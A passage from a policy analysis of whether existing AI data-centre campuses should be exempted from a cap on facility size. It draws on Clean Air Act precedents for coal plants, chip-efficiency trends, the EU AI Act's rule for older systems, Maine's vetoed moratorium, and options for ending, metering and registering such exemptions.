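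The site can outlast several sets of chips. Industrial buildings and substations generally last for decades with maintenance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model 12 years of operation, enough for three sets of chips, and assume the site is still worth eight times its average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at the end.

A power connection is also slow to replace. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about 30 months to start operating if it waits for the grid, or 18 months if it generates its own power. An owner who already has a gigawatt of power has good reason to keep the site. The coal precedent therefore applies almost unchanged to an exemption attached to the site.

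### What replacing the chips would do

The coal exemption mostly preserved old technology, whereas exempting an AI campus as a site would let its owner keep installing the newest chips. Suppose an exempt campus has 1 GW of computing hardware, equivalent to 1.2 million H100s (about as many per gigawatt as Colossus 2), and its owner replaces every chip every four years without drawing more power.

The increase in capacity depends on how quickly chips improve per watt. Epoch AI's latest estimate is roughly 40% a year, but Epoch AI also gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which works out at only 29% a year. Its *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of about two years, which is consistent with 40%. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year.

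| Improvement per watt | Capacity after the first refresh (year 4) | Capacity after the second refresh (year 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% a year | 4.6 million H100-equivalents (3.8 times the original) | 17.7 million (15 times) |
| 32% a year | 3.6 million (3 times) | 10.8 million (9 times) |
| 29% a year | 3.4 million (2.8 times) | 9.4 million (7.8 times) |

Even at the slowest rate, the campus would have about two and a half times the capacity of Meta's Hyperion campus after the second refresh. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* projects that Hyperion will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

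Chips may improve more slowly in future. They have gained speed partly by using less precise numbers, since halving the bits roughly doubles the operations per second. AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little room to go further. But operations per second can understate how useful new chips are, because AI agents also need fast memory and fast links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

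A refresh would also be good value. Epoch AI finds that computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so refilling 1 GW should cost roughly the same each time, or about $26 billion by the earlier estimate for servers and networking. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that the two trends roughly cancel out, but warn that an error of a few percentage points in either would change the result considerably.

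The renovation at Port Washington was meant to restore capacity the plant had lost, whereas a chip refresh would triple or quadruple a campus's capacity. The refresh would also cost about two thirds as much as a new campus, which is above the 50% at which EPA treats an old boiler as rebuilt. This makes the precedent stronger, because an exempt coal plant could run for more hours after a renovation but could not become fifteen times as large.

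If the owner could not replace the chips, the campus's lead over new sites would depend on whether the cap limited power or computing capacity. Suppose the cap is 500 MW, half the exempt campus's power. A new 500 MW site could match the campus's computing capacity once chips had doubled in efficiency, which would take 2 to 2.7 years. If the cap were 600,000 H100-equivalents, the exempt campus would have twice the computing capacity of the largest permitted new site until the campus's chips failed.

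### Better algorithms help every site

Developers also get more from the same hardware over time. Scher and colleagues note that better algorithms and data make models trained with a given amount of computing more capable, so their draft treaty restricts some AI research as well as training. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that governments would have to keep lowering a limit on computing to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities.

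Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed for any given result each year. After one year, a site with 600,000 H100-equivalents could do what the frozen campus of 1.2 million could do at the start. The frozen campus would have improved by the same factor, so it would still be a year ahead of the smaller site. If the halving took two years, the campus would be two years ahead.

Better algorithms developed elsewhere can increase what an existing AI campus can do, while nothing comparable raises a coal boiler's emissions. This difference doesn't affect whether existing campuses deserve an exemption, because better algorithms help exempt and capped sites in the same proportion. They are a reason to lower the cap over time, whatever the government does about existing campuses.

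### Complying would need no new equipment

One of the better arguments for the coal exemption was that scrubbers were difficult to fit to old plants. The owner of an AI campus above the cap would not need a comparable retrofit, because they could get below the cap by switching off some chips or moving them to another site.

The owner would lose money while the chips were idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay in opening a 100 MW American data centre costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value. At that rate, keeping 500 MW of chips idle for a year would cost about $2.75 billion. The true loss would probably be larger, because this owner would already have paid for chips that were losing value, while the owner of a delayed project has usually not yet received them.

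An owner with enough notice could avoid much of this loss by preparing another site before moving the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The coal plant is therefore a weaker precedent for exempting a campus at all, since the owner mainly needs time and another site for the chips.

### An exempt campus might have no rivals

Competitors of an exempt coal plant could still build plants just as large if they paid for pollution controls. In Hsu's example, the exemption gave a 600 MW plant an advantage worth at least $150 million, or 25% of the cost of building it without controls.

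Under a facility cap, nobody could lawfully build another campus as large as an exempt one at any price. Because the owner of an exempt campus couldn't replace it with an equal, they would keep it for as long as it earned more than it cost to run. This should make new source bias considerably stronger than it was for coal.

But a company might get the same result by linking several smaller sites. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) thinks the limits of individual power plants are unlikely to stop AI companies, which could connect data centres by fibre-optic cable and train a model across them. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises a study of how a company could spread a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. According to the study, developers are likely to build single sites of several gigawatts first, which suggests that one large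 site is still easier.

Suppose two linked 500 MW sites can do the work of one 1 GW campus but cost 10% more, counting the links and the lost efficiency. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the exemption would be worth about $3.8 billion. This is far more than in Hsu's example but a much smaller share of the facility's cost, so the campus owner's advantage over competitors would be proportionally smaller than a coal plant owner's.

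If the law counted linked sites as one campus, competitors could no longer get around the cap by linking smaller sites. This would also make the exemption more valuable, because it would then be worth whatever the owner could earn from training larger models than anyone else. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that stronger models bring more customers and revenue, as well as better tools for building the next model, so the advantage could grow.

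Much of a campus's work would not need a single large site. A company can serve users from many places. At each of the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of research and development spending on computing. Much of the rest went on experiments and models they never released, and a company could presumably run many of these at smaller sites. Scarcity therefore strengthens the coal precedent mainly for large training runs, and only if linking sites is illegal or inefficient.

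### Pollution adds up, but one training run might be enough

Each ton of sulphur dioxide adds to the harm from the tons before it. If a government regulates 90 of 100 identical coal plants and exempts the other ten, about a tenth of the original pollution remains, plus whatever the controls at the regulated plants fail to catch. Closing an exempt plant after four years instead of forty avoids 90% of its future emissions.

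Some harms from AI may add up in a similar way. For example, criminals might commit more fraud with AI as the total computing power available to them rises. In that case, exempting a few campuses would make little difference, because most AI chips are elsewhere. The five largest campuses have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents between them. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Even without an exemption, a cap on the size of each campus would do little to reduce this kind of harm.

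People who want to limit large training runs mostly fear that a large enough run could produce an AI system that humans cannot control. If they are right, the danger depends on whether anyone can carry out such a run, and a single exempt campus might be enough. For example, under a cap of 600,000 H100-equivalents, one exempt campus might have 1.2 million, twice the limit.

| Smallest campus that could do the harm | Effect of the exemption |
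|---|---|
| Below 600,000 H100-equivalents | None, because new sites within the cap could do it too |
| Between 600,000 and 1.2 million | The exempt campus could do it and no new site could |
| Above 1.2 million | None until the owner installs better chips |

If chips improve by 40% a year, the first refresh would raise the top of the middle range from 1.2 million to 4.6 million, and the second to 17.7 million. Most of the added danger could therefore come from new chips rather than the ones the government originally exempted.

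Nobody knows which row of the table is correct. Scher and colleagues propose a low limit because, they concede, the scale of training that would produce dangerous capabilities is unknown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the size of a training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk, and says that governments may eventually also need to limit further training of finished models and how companies run them.

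The cap would also be less absolute than the table suggests, because a smaller site can train for longer. Ostrovsky puts recent frontier training runs at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If the chips ran at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, a run a hundred times larger would take about 97 days at the exempt campus and about 195 days at a site at the cap. Unless the government also limited training runs, the cap would mostly delay this kind of harm, and the exemption would cut the training time by about half.

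The coal studies' estimates of tons and dollars don't apply to this kind of danger. But the precedent becomes more worrying, because keeping the exemption short would not reliably limit the harm. A campus could complete a dangerous training run within months, and its owner could then copy the model to smaller sites. A coal plant stops polluting on the day it closes, but closing the campus would not remove those copies.

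### Campuses are easy to see, but their chips are not

Coal regulators knew where the plants were but often missed the work done inside them. Above-cap campuses would be just as easy to find. There are only a handful of the largest campuses, compared with more than a thousand exempt boilers, so a regulator could inspect each of these campuses closely.

An AI campus would be very difficult to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can mostly detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10 MW figure rests on a single study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed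 all four below it.

Owners can also hide sites deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. A campus above a cap of 600,000 would be at least six times the size of the largest of these. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of large sites abroad. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

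A chip refresh would be much harder to see from outside. If the campus still drew 1 GW, its computing capacity could nearly quadruple with the same fans and power lines. A regulator who relied on satellite images could miss the upgrade, just as EPA missed boiler repairs.

Regulators would be more likely to notice a campus buying new chips than a coal plant being upgraded. A 1 GW campus would need at least 400,000 new chips, if each drew 1,000 watts and the chips used about 40% of the site's power. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through this supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Governments that did so could learn of a refresh before the owner installed the chips. The long delays in coal enforcement would then be a weaker precedent, though the precedent would still apply if governments neither tracked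 chips nor inspected campuses.

A cap on each facility's power would not by itself make computing hard to find, though an owner might argue that one visible campus is safer than many scattered sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government trying to evade a ban on large training runs might spread the work over many sites, and that inspectors may have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips. But the owner of a 1 GW campus could comply with a 500 MW cap by splitting the campus in two, and both halves would still be easy to find. Satellites would begin to miss sites only if the owner split the campus into more than a hundred, each below 10 MW.

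## What rules would decide which campuses are exempt, and for how long?

A law that exempted above-cap campuses would need a cut-off date, a list of changes that end the exemption, a point at which the exemption ends regardless, and someone to keep the records. No published proposal for a facility cap appears to set out all of these, so the terms suggested here are inferred from other laws unless a named source proposes them. The examples again use the invented campus with 1 GW of hardware and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and assume a cap of 600,000.

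### Which campuses existed on the cut-off date

If a law exempts whatever exists on the day it takes effect, companies have a reason to build before then. Congress dealt with this in the NSPS by counting a plant as new if its construction began after EPA proposed the standard, so an owner could not avoid the standard by breaking ground between the proposal and the final version.

The drawback of using the proposal date as the cutoff is that owners have to build before they know what the final rule will require. Suppose a government proposes a cap of 1,000 MW, a company starts a 700 MW campus, and the final cap is 500 MW. The campus is now over the limit even though the company tried to comply. A legislature could give such companies extra time without exempting everyone who started after the proposal. Choosing the right date is harder when a cap needs legislation, because most bills fail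 and investors cannot treat each one as law. A reasonable compromise would be the day a government publishes a bill that it has the votes to pass.

The law must also specify what an owner has to have done by the cut-off date. The 1977 amendments exempted projects from the new permit requirement for areas with clean air if construction had "commenced" by 7 August 1977. EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026), a proposed rule, explains that the owner needed to have all the other permits the project required. The owner also had to have either started a continuous programme of work on the site or signed contracts to do so that would be costly to cancel.

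A contract test would favor AI companies because they arrange sites, power and chips years in advance. Suppose that on the cut-off date, the owner of the example campus has signed every contract and finished the buildings for the full 1 GW, but has installed only 100 MW of chips.

| What the owner must have done | Capacity that counts as existing |
|---|---|
| Signed contracts | 1.2 million H100-equivalents |
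| Finished the buildings | 1.2 million |
| Installed the chips | 120,000, which is within the cap, so the campus needs no exemption |

The last test fits a facility cap best, because the cap limits chips. It would also stop owners from claiming an exemption for planned growth. A test based on contracts might exempt all of the planned expansion at New Carlisle, which would nearly double that campus.

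Owners of half-finished campuses would object that they had lawfully spent billions, though they could still fill the buildings up to the cap and install the remaining chips elsewhere. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utility works, the half of the example campus above the cap would have cost about $6 billion. The owner would recover some of that if they could rent out the space for ordinary computing. The money already spent is a good argument for compensation or a delay, but not for letting the owner install another 900 MW of chips.

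### What an owner may build before getting permission

EPA's proposal addresses the related question of how much an owner may build before receiving an NSR permit. The regulations forbid an owner to "begin actual construction" without one. EPA has not changed its definition of that phrase since 1980, but it has changed its interpretation.

In an October 1978 memorandum, EPA advised basing decisions about what a company could build before it had a permit on how the parts of the project depended on each other. For example, a company could put up a building for exempt boilers before it had a permit for the diesel engines that would share the building, as long as it left out the engines' footings and pipes. Two months later EPA replaced this approach with a national list, which allowed owners to plan, order equipment, clear and level the site, and store materials, but not to lay foundations,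 pave, or bury pipes.

EPA wanted to stop work early because it would be "extremely difficult" to refuse a permit if that left a finished part of a project standing idle, and it did not want "a 'white elephant' on our hands later on". In 1995 it told Minnesota that owners could not pour footings early, even in cold-weather states, because an owner who had made a large investment could later argue that a refusal was unreasonable. In 1996 EPA called this problem "equity in the ground".

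In its May 2026 proposal, EPA rejects that reasoning. It now argues that the Clean Air Act requires a permit only for things that emit pollution, and that nothing in the Act suggests Congress was worried about owners gaining leverage over regulators. Before getting a permit, an owner could lay utility lines, pave, pour concrete pads and build foundations, walls and roofs, if none of these had features designed specifically for polluting equipment. The owner would build "at their own risk" and bear the loss if the state refused the permit.

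EPA had already moved in this direction in September 2025, when it told officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, that they could let the chipmaker TSMC build the shell of a factory before the company had a permit. In its press release on the proposal, EPA (2026) named data centres among the projects that would benefit. They would benefit a great deal, because the parts of a campus that emit air pollution are mostly its backup generators and any turbines that supply its power. An owner might therefore finish most of the buildings before a regulator had approved anything. As of October 2026 the rule was still a proposal, according to the National Law Review.

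In *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026), the Natural Resources Defense Council and ten other groups argue that the Act requires a permit for a whole facility, not just its polluting parts. They point out that in areas with dirty air, the regulator must compare alternative sites and sizes before granting a permit. This comparison would mean little if the owner had already put up the buildings at its preferred site.

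The groups have the better argument about how permits work in practice. Even if an owner formally accepts the risk of a refusal, officials will find it harder to refuse a permit once the building is finished. A facility cap would have the same problem. If owners could complete 1 GW campuses while legislators debated a 500 MW limit, the empty buildings would strengthen the case for a generous exemption.

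EPA's late starting point for construction helps owners who need a permit before they start, because they can do more work without one. If legislators used it to define an existing campus, however, fewer owners would qualify for the exemption. EPA reasons that construction begins with the equipment that the law regulates. Under a facility cap that equipment is chips, so an owner with only empty buildings would not yet have started.

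### The half-permitted project that stopped Maine's moratorium

In 2026, Maine nearly adopted the first statewide moratorium on large data centres in the United States. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local agencies from issuing permits for data centres of 20 MW or more until 1 November 2027, while a 13-member council studied where they should go. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026) reports that agencies could not have accepted applications to build or operate new ones. Existing data centres did not need an exemption because the bill withheld permits for new ones.

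A $550 million data centre planned for a former paper mill in Jay was a difficult case because it fell between the two. The project was under contract and had received several permits, and the town had lost its main employer when the mill closed in 2023. *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban* (Budion, 2026) reports that legislators tried to add an exemption process for Jay and for a second project in Sanford, but could not pass it. The Jay project would have inherited the mill's agreement for 82 MW from the grid, about four times the bill's threshold.

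Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. She wrote in her veto letter that a moratorium was appropriate and that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). Five days later the House voted 72–65 to override the veto (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*), 20 votes short of the required two thirds.

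Exempting the Jay project would apparently have let the moratorium become law, though nobody can check what Mills would have done with a different bill. Seth Berry, who directs a group that campaigned for the moratorium, called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse". If the exemption had worked, one exempt project in exchange for an 18-month pause on all the others would have been a good trade for the bill's supporters. Under the 1977 definition, Jay would not have qualified as long as it still needed any other permit. Maine's legislators could have set a more lenient rule, for example by exempting projects that had at least one major permit and a signed contract on the day the bill was introduced.

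The federal moratorium bills from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would be stricter on sites already running than Maine's would have been, because they would also forbid upgrades. For a facility cap, the rule on upgrades matters more than the rule on a few half-built projects, because an upgrade can make an exempt campus several times as powerful.

### Changes that would end the exemption

Under EPA's hourly and annual tests for old coal plants, the same repair could pass one and fail the other. This could also happen to a change at an AI campus if one test measured peak capacity and another measured how much computing the campus did in a year. If the example campus keeps its chips busy 70% of the time, it uses about 7.4 billion chip-hours a year, where a chip-hour is one H100-equivalent working for one hour.

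| Change | Peak capacity | Yearly chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| New chips double capacity, but are busy only 35% of the time | Up 100% | No change |
| Better cooling and software keep the old chips busy 90% of the time | No change | Up 29% |
| A new hall adds 300,000 H100-equivalents, busy 70% of the time | Up 25% | Up 25% |
| Faster links join two halls that had worked separately | No change | No change |
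| The owner restarts the campus after two idle years | No change from before the shutdown | Up from zero, or no change if the baseline is the last working year |

The right test depends on the harm legislators want to prevent. Yearly chip-hours are a reasonable measure if the concern is fraud or electricity use, which grow with the total amount of computing. If legislators fear a single very large training run, they should measure peak capacity. In the first row of the table, the owner could run all 2.4 million H100-equivalents at full speed for 128 days and switch them off for the rest of the year. The yearly total would not change, but the campus could complete a training run twice as large in the same time.

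Neither measure would detect the faster links. Training depends on fast links, so two separate halls of 600,000 H100-equivalents might each be limited to their own training runs. Joining them could double the largest run the campus can do without adding any chips. A law aimed at training would therefore need to list network upgrades separately.

A workable rule might give each exempt campus a ceiling equal to its installed capacity on the cut-off date, measured in H100-equivalents. The owner could replace failed chips within that ceiling, so regulators would not have to decide whether a replacement was routine. For example, the owner could replace 100,000 failed H100s with 25,000 newer chips, each equivalent to four H100s. Exceeding the ceiling would end the exemption, and the owner would have to shrink the campus to the cap it had been exempt from.

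A larger power supply would not need to end a campus's exemption, because it changes nothing until the owner installs more chips, but it would be a good reason for an inspection.

A ceiling on computing capacity would discourage owners from buying efficient equipment much less than the modification rule for coal plants did. If chips become 40% more efficient each year, as expected, they will be 3.8 times as efficient after four years. An owner who installed them could keep 1.2 million H100-equivalents and cut the campus's power from 1 GW to about 260 MW. The owner would lose only the extra computing, which the ceiling is meant to limit. Detroit Edison accepted a similar limit when it installed better turbine blades and agreed not to raise its plant's output.

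The conversion into H100-equivalents is a weaker point. If the law compares chips by their speed at one kind of arithmetic, manufacturers can make chips more useful by improving other features, such as memory, without changing their H100-equivalent rating. The regulator would therefore have to update the formula from time to time. Each new formula should apply only to chips installed after it takes effect, so that owners don't lose an exemption because the formula changed.

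Idle campuses would also need a rule. In 2023 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in a refinery case that "construction" under the Clean Air Act does not include restarting a facility, and EPA's present policy on idle plants is similar. If a cap worked the same way, an owner could switch off an exempt campus when demand was low and restart it years later without losing the exemption. An exemption that lapsed after twelve idle months would prevent this, and a campus that has been idle for a year has much less claim to protection than one that people depend on. The rule would have to allow for fires and long repairs.

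### The European Union's rule for older AI systems

The European Union's AI Act already has a modification rule, although it covers AI systems rather than the sites that house them. The Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people by their faces or control the safety of a product. Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when those duties take effect is exempt from them until its design changes significantly.

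The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Article 111 uses the same dates to decide which systems count as existing, so the postponement also enlarged the exemption. A facial recognition system first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply under the original date of 2 August 2026, but can now stay exempt as long as its design does not change significantly.

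A legislature could easily make the same mistake with a facility cap. If it postponed the cap by 16 months and exempted every campus that existed when the cap took effect, owners would have 16 more months to build exempt campuses. At the recent rate of growth, the largest site would be nearly five times as powerful by then. The legislature could avoid this by writing a calendar date for the cut-off into the law, separate from the date the cap takes effect.

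The European exemption also covers designs rather than individual units. According to the preamble, a company that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements. A similar rule for power plants would have let utilities keep building new boilers to any design they had used before 1971. The rule makes some sense for products, because retesting an unchanged design for each customer would be wasteful. It would be a poor model for campuses, because an owner could claim that a second site built to the same plans was also exempt.

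The amended article sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" change. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but leaves companies and regulators to argue about individual updates, as utilities and EPA did about boiler tubes. The article also gives companies a reason not to redesign an old system, even to make it safer, because the redesign could trigger the full set of duties.

Some systems also have a deadline. Companies and public bodies must bring high-risk systems intended for public authorities into compliance by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed, but commercial high-risk systems have no such deadline. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have until 2 December 2026 to mark the output as AI-generated if the systems were on the market before 2 August 2026. In both cases legislators gave owners time to comply but did not exempt old systems permanently.

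### Ten years under each kind of ending

The simplest way to end a campus's exemption from a facility cap is to set a fixed date. The law could instead give exempt campuses a limited budget of chip-hours, similar to Europe's limits on the operating hours of old power plants, or lower each campus's ceiling every year. It could also borrow amortisation from zoning, which would let a campus stay above the cap until its owner has recovered the investment.

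Suppose the example campus is brand new when the cap takes effect, its ceiling is 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and its chips run all the time. If its exemption never expired, the campus would use 6 million chip-years (of 8,760 chip-hours each) above the cap in ten years, which is half its total use. In the table, the fixed date, the budget and the declining ceiling are each set to allow 3 million chip-years above the cap.

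| Ending | Capacity after 3 years | Capacity after 7 years | Use above the cap over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 6.0 million chip-years |
| Fixed date, after 5 years | 1.2 million | 600,000 | 3.0 million |
| Budget of 3 million chip-years above the cap | Up to 1.2 million | Up to 1.2 million, if the owner has saved enough of the budget | 3.0 million |
| Ceiling that falls evenly to the cap over 10 years | 1.02 million | 780,000 | 3.0 million |
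| Amortisation over 6 years | 1.2 million | 600,000 | 3.6 million |

The budget worked well for sulphur dioxide because each hour of operation did about the same harm, but it might be the worst choice for large training runs. By the estimate used earlier, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take 97 days on the full campus and use only about 160,000 chip-years of the budget, so the owner could complete 18 such runs over the decade. An owner who expected better algorithms could save the budget for later years, when the same chips could produce a more capable model. The law could forbid using the budget for training, but an inspector would then have to check what the chips were doing as well as how long they ran.

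A fixed date is much easier to enforce, but the government could postpone it, as California did with its coastal power plants. Officials there delayed the closures because closing a plant meant losing all its electricity at once. An AI campus can shrink gradually. Under the falling ceiling, the owner of the example campus would switch off or move 60,000 H100-equivalents each year, which is about 50 MW of hardware. A government could still suspend the schedule, but by year 7 the owner would already have removed 70% of the campus's excess capacity.

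The falling ceiling also has a drawback, because it would let the campus stay above the cap five years longer than the fixed date would. After seven years, the 10²⁸ FLOP run would take about 149 days there, compared with 195 at a site within the cap. If a campus just above the cap is dangerous, the fixed date is safer, provided the government keeps to it.

Amortisation comes closest to setting an exemption length that is fair to the owner, but it depends on the campus's earnings after running costs, a figure the owner controls. Epoch AI estimates that the campus cost $38 billion. If investors require a return of 8%, those earnings determine how long the exemption lasts.

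| Yearly earnings after running costs | Years to recover $38 billion |
|---|---|
| $12 billion | 3.8 |
| $8 billion | 6.2 |
| $6 billion | 9.2 |

An owner would therefore benefit from reporting low earnings. This would not be hard if a close partner used the campus, since the two companies could agree on a low rent and make up the difference in some other way. The regulator could avoid the problem by making the calculation once, from typical costs and prices, and applying the result to every campus. It would then be using amortisation to choose the fixed date rather than to replace it.

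The years an owner ran a campus before the cap should count towards the six-year exemption. A campus that was already two years old when the cap began would have about four years left. Buying new chips should not restart the exemption, or an owner could stay exempt forever by buying more every few years.

Whether the campus has a ceiling matters more than how its exemption ends. Without a ceiling, if the owner could install the newest chips in years 4 and 8, and performance per watt improved by 40% a year, the campus would use about 53 million chip-years above the cap in ten years, compared with 6 million with a ceiling. Even a five-year exemption without a ceiling would allow 6.4 million, more than a ten-year exemption with one. Legislators with limited political strength should therefore secure the ceiling before they argue about the date.

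### A register, meters and someone to settle disputes

The United States never kept a complete list of the boilers it had exempted, so Bialek and colleagues had to reconstruct one decades later. Without such a list, a regulator cannot easily tell when an owner has lost an exemption, and the public has no way to know how much harm the exemption is doing.

Few campuses would be above the cap, so a register would cost little. The law could give owners 90 days to claim an exemption and refuse it to anyone who missed the deadline. Each entry would record the owner, the site's boundary and ceiling, the links between its halls and the date the exemption ends. The MIRI draft treaty would also create a register, but for monitoring rather than for granting exemptions.

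The register could publish each campus's ceiling and end date, while the regulator keeps the detailed inventory of chips confidential. Owners might object that a public list would help thieves and foreign spies, but it would reveal little, because Epoch AI already publishes the locations and estimated capacities of the largest sites.

Existing permit records would be a poor basis for deciding which campuses are exempt. Boston 25 News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark* describes an EPA plan to stop requiring states to notify the public before they issue air permits to smaller sources of pollution, which can include data centres. An EPA spokeswoman said the plan only lets states choose their own procedures. Even so, a campus that would appear in one state's public notices might not appear in another's.

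Electricity meters would show when an owner had added a hall but not when they had replaced the chips, so the regulator would need to count chips as they arrived and left, and check serial numbers on visits. The regulator could still use meter readings to test the owner's records. If the owner reported that most chips had been idle in March while the campus drew nearly its full power, the regulator would know to question the report.

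A dispute over an exemption can centre on one word in the rules, as a current lawsuit over gas turbines shows. In 2026 EPA created lighter requirements for "temporary" turbines that stay at one location for up to 24 months. The NAACP, a civil rights group, has sued xAI over 50 turbines at a data centre in Mississippi, arguing that they are not temporary and need full NSR permits. In June the Justice Department claimed a right to intervene in the case and effectively override it, according to the National Law Review. If the courts agree, private groups could lose much of their power to enforce the Clean Air Act when the government prefers not to.

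New Source Review (NSR) let owners judge for themselves whether a repair needed a permit, but the law for AI campuses could require the regulator's approval before any upgrade. An owner who wanted to install new chips or faster links would have to notify the regulator and wait for approval. The regulator would have 60 days to decide whether the campus would stay below its ceiling.

Companies would complain about the delay, with some reason. A 60-day wait would cost a 1 GW campus about $900 million, by the earlier estimate for delayed projects. But that estimate is for a site that earns nothing while it waits. The owner of an existing campus could keep running the old chips until the decision came. Most owners also order chips months ahead, so they could apply while waiting for delivery.

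A more serious worry is that the regulator would change its mind with each new government, for example by reinterpreting a word like "significant", as EPA has done with "begin actual construction". Putting the ceilings and end dates in the statute would leave the regulator less to reinterpret. The law could also let outsiders challenge a decision in court within 60 days, and bar the government from blocking a challenge by taking over the case. Legislators could still repeal any of this, but only by a public vote.
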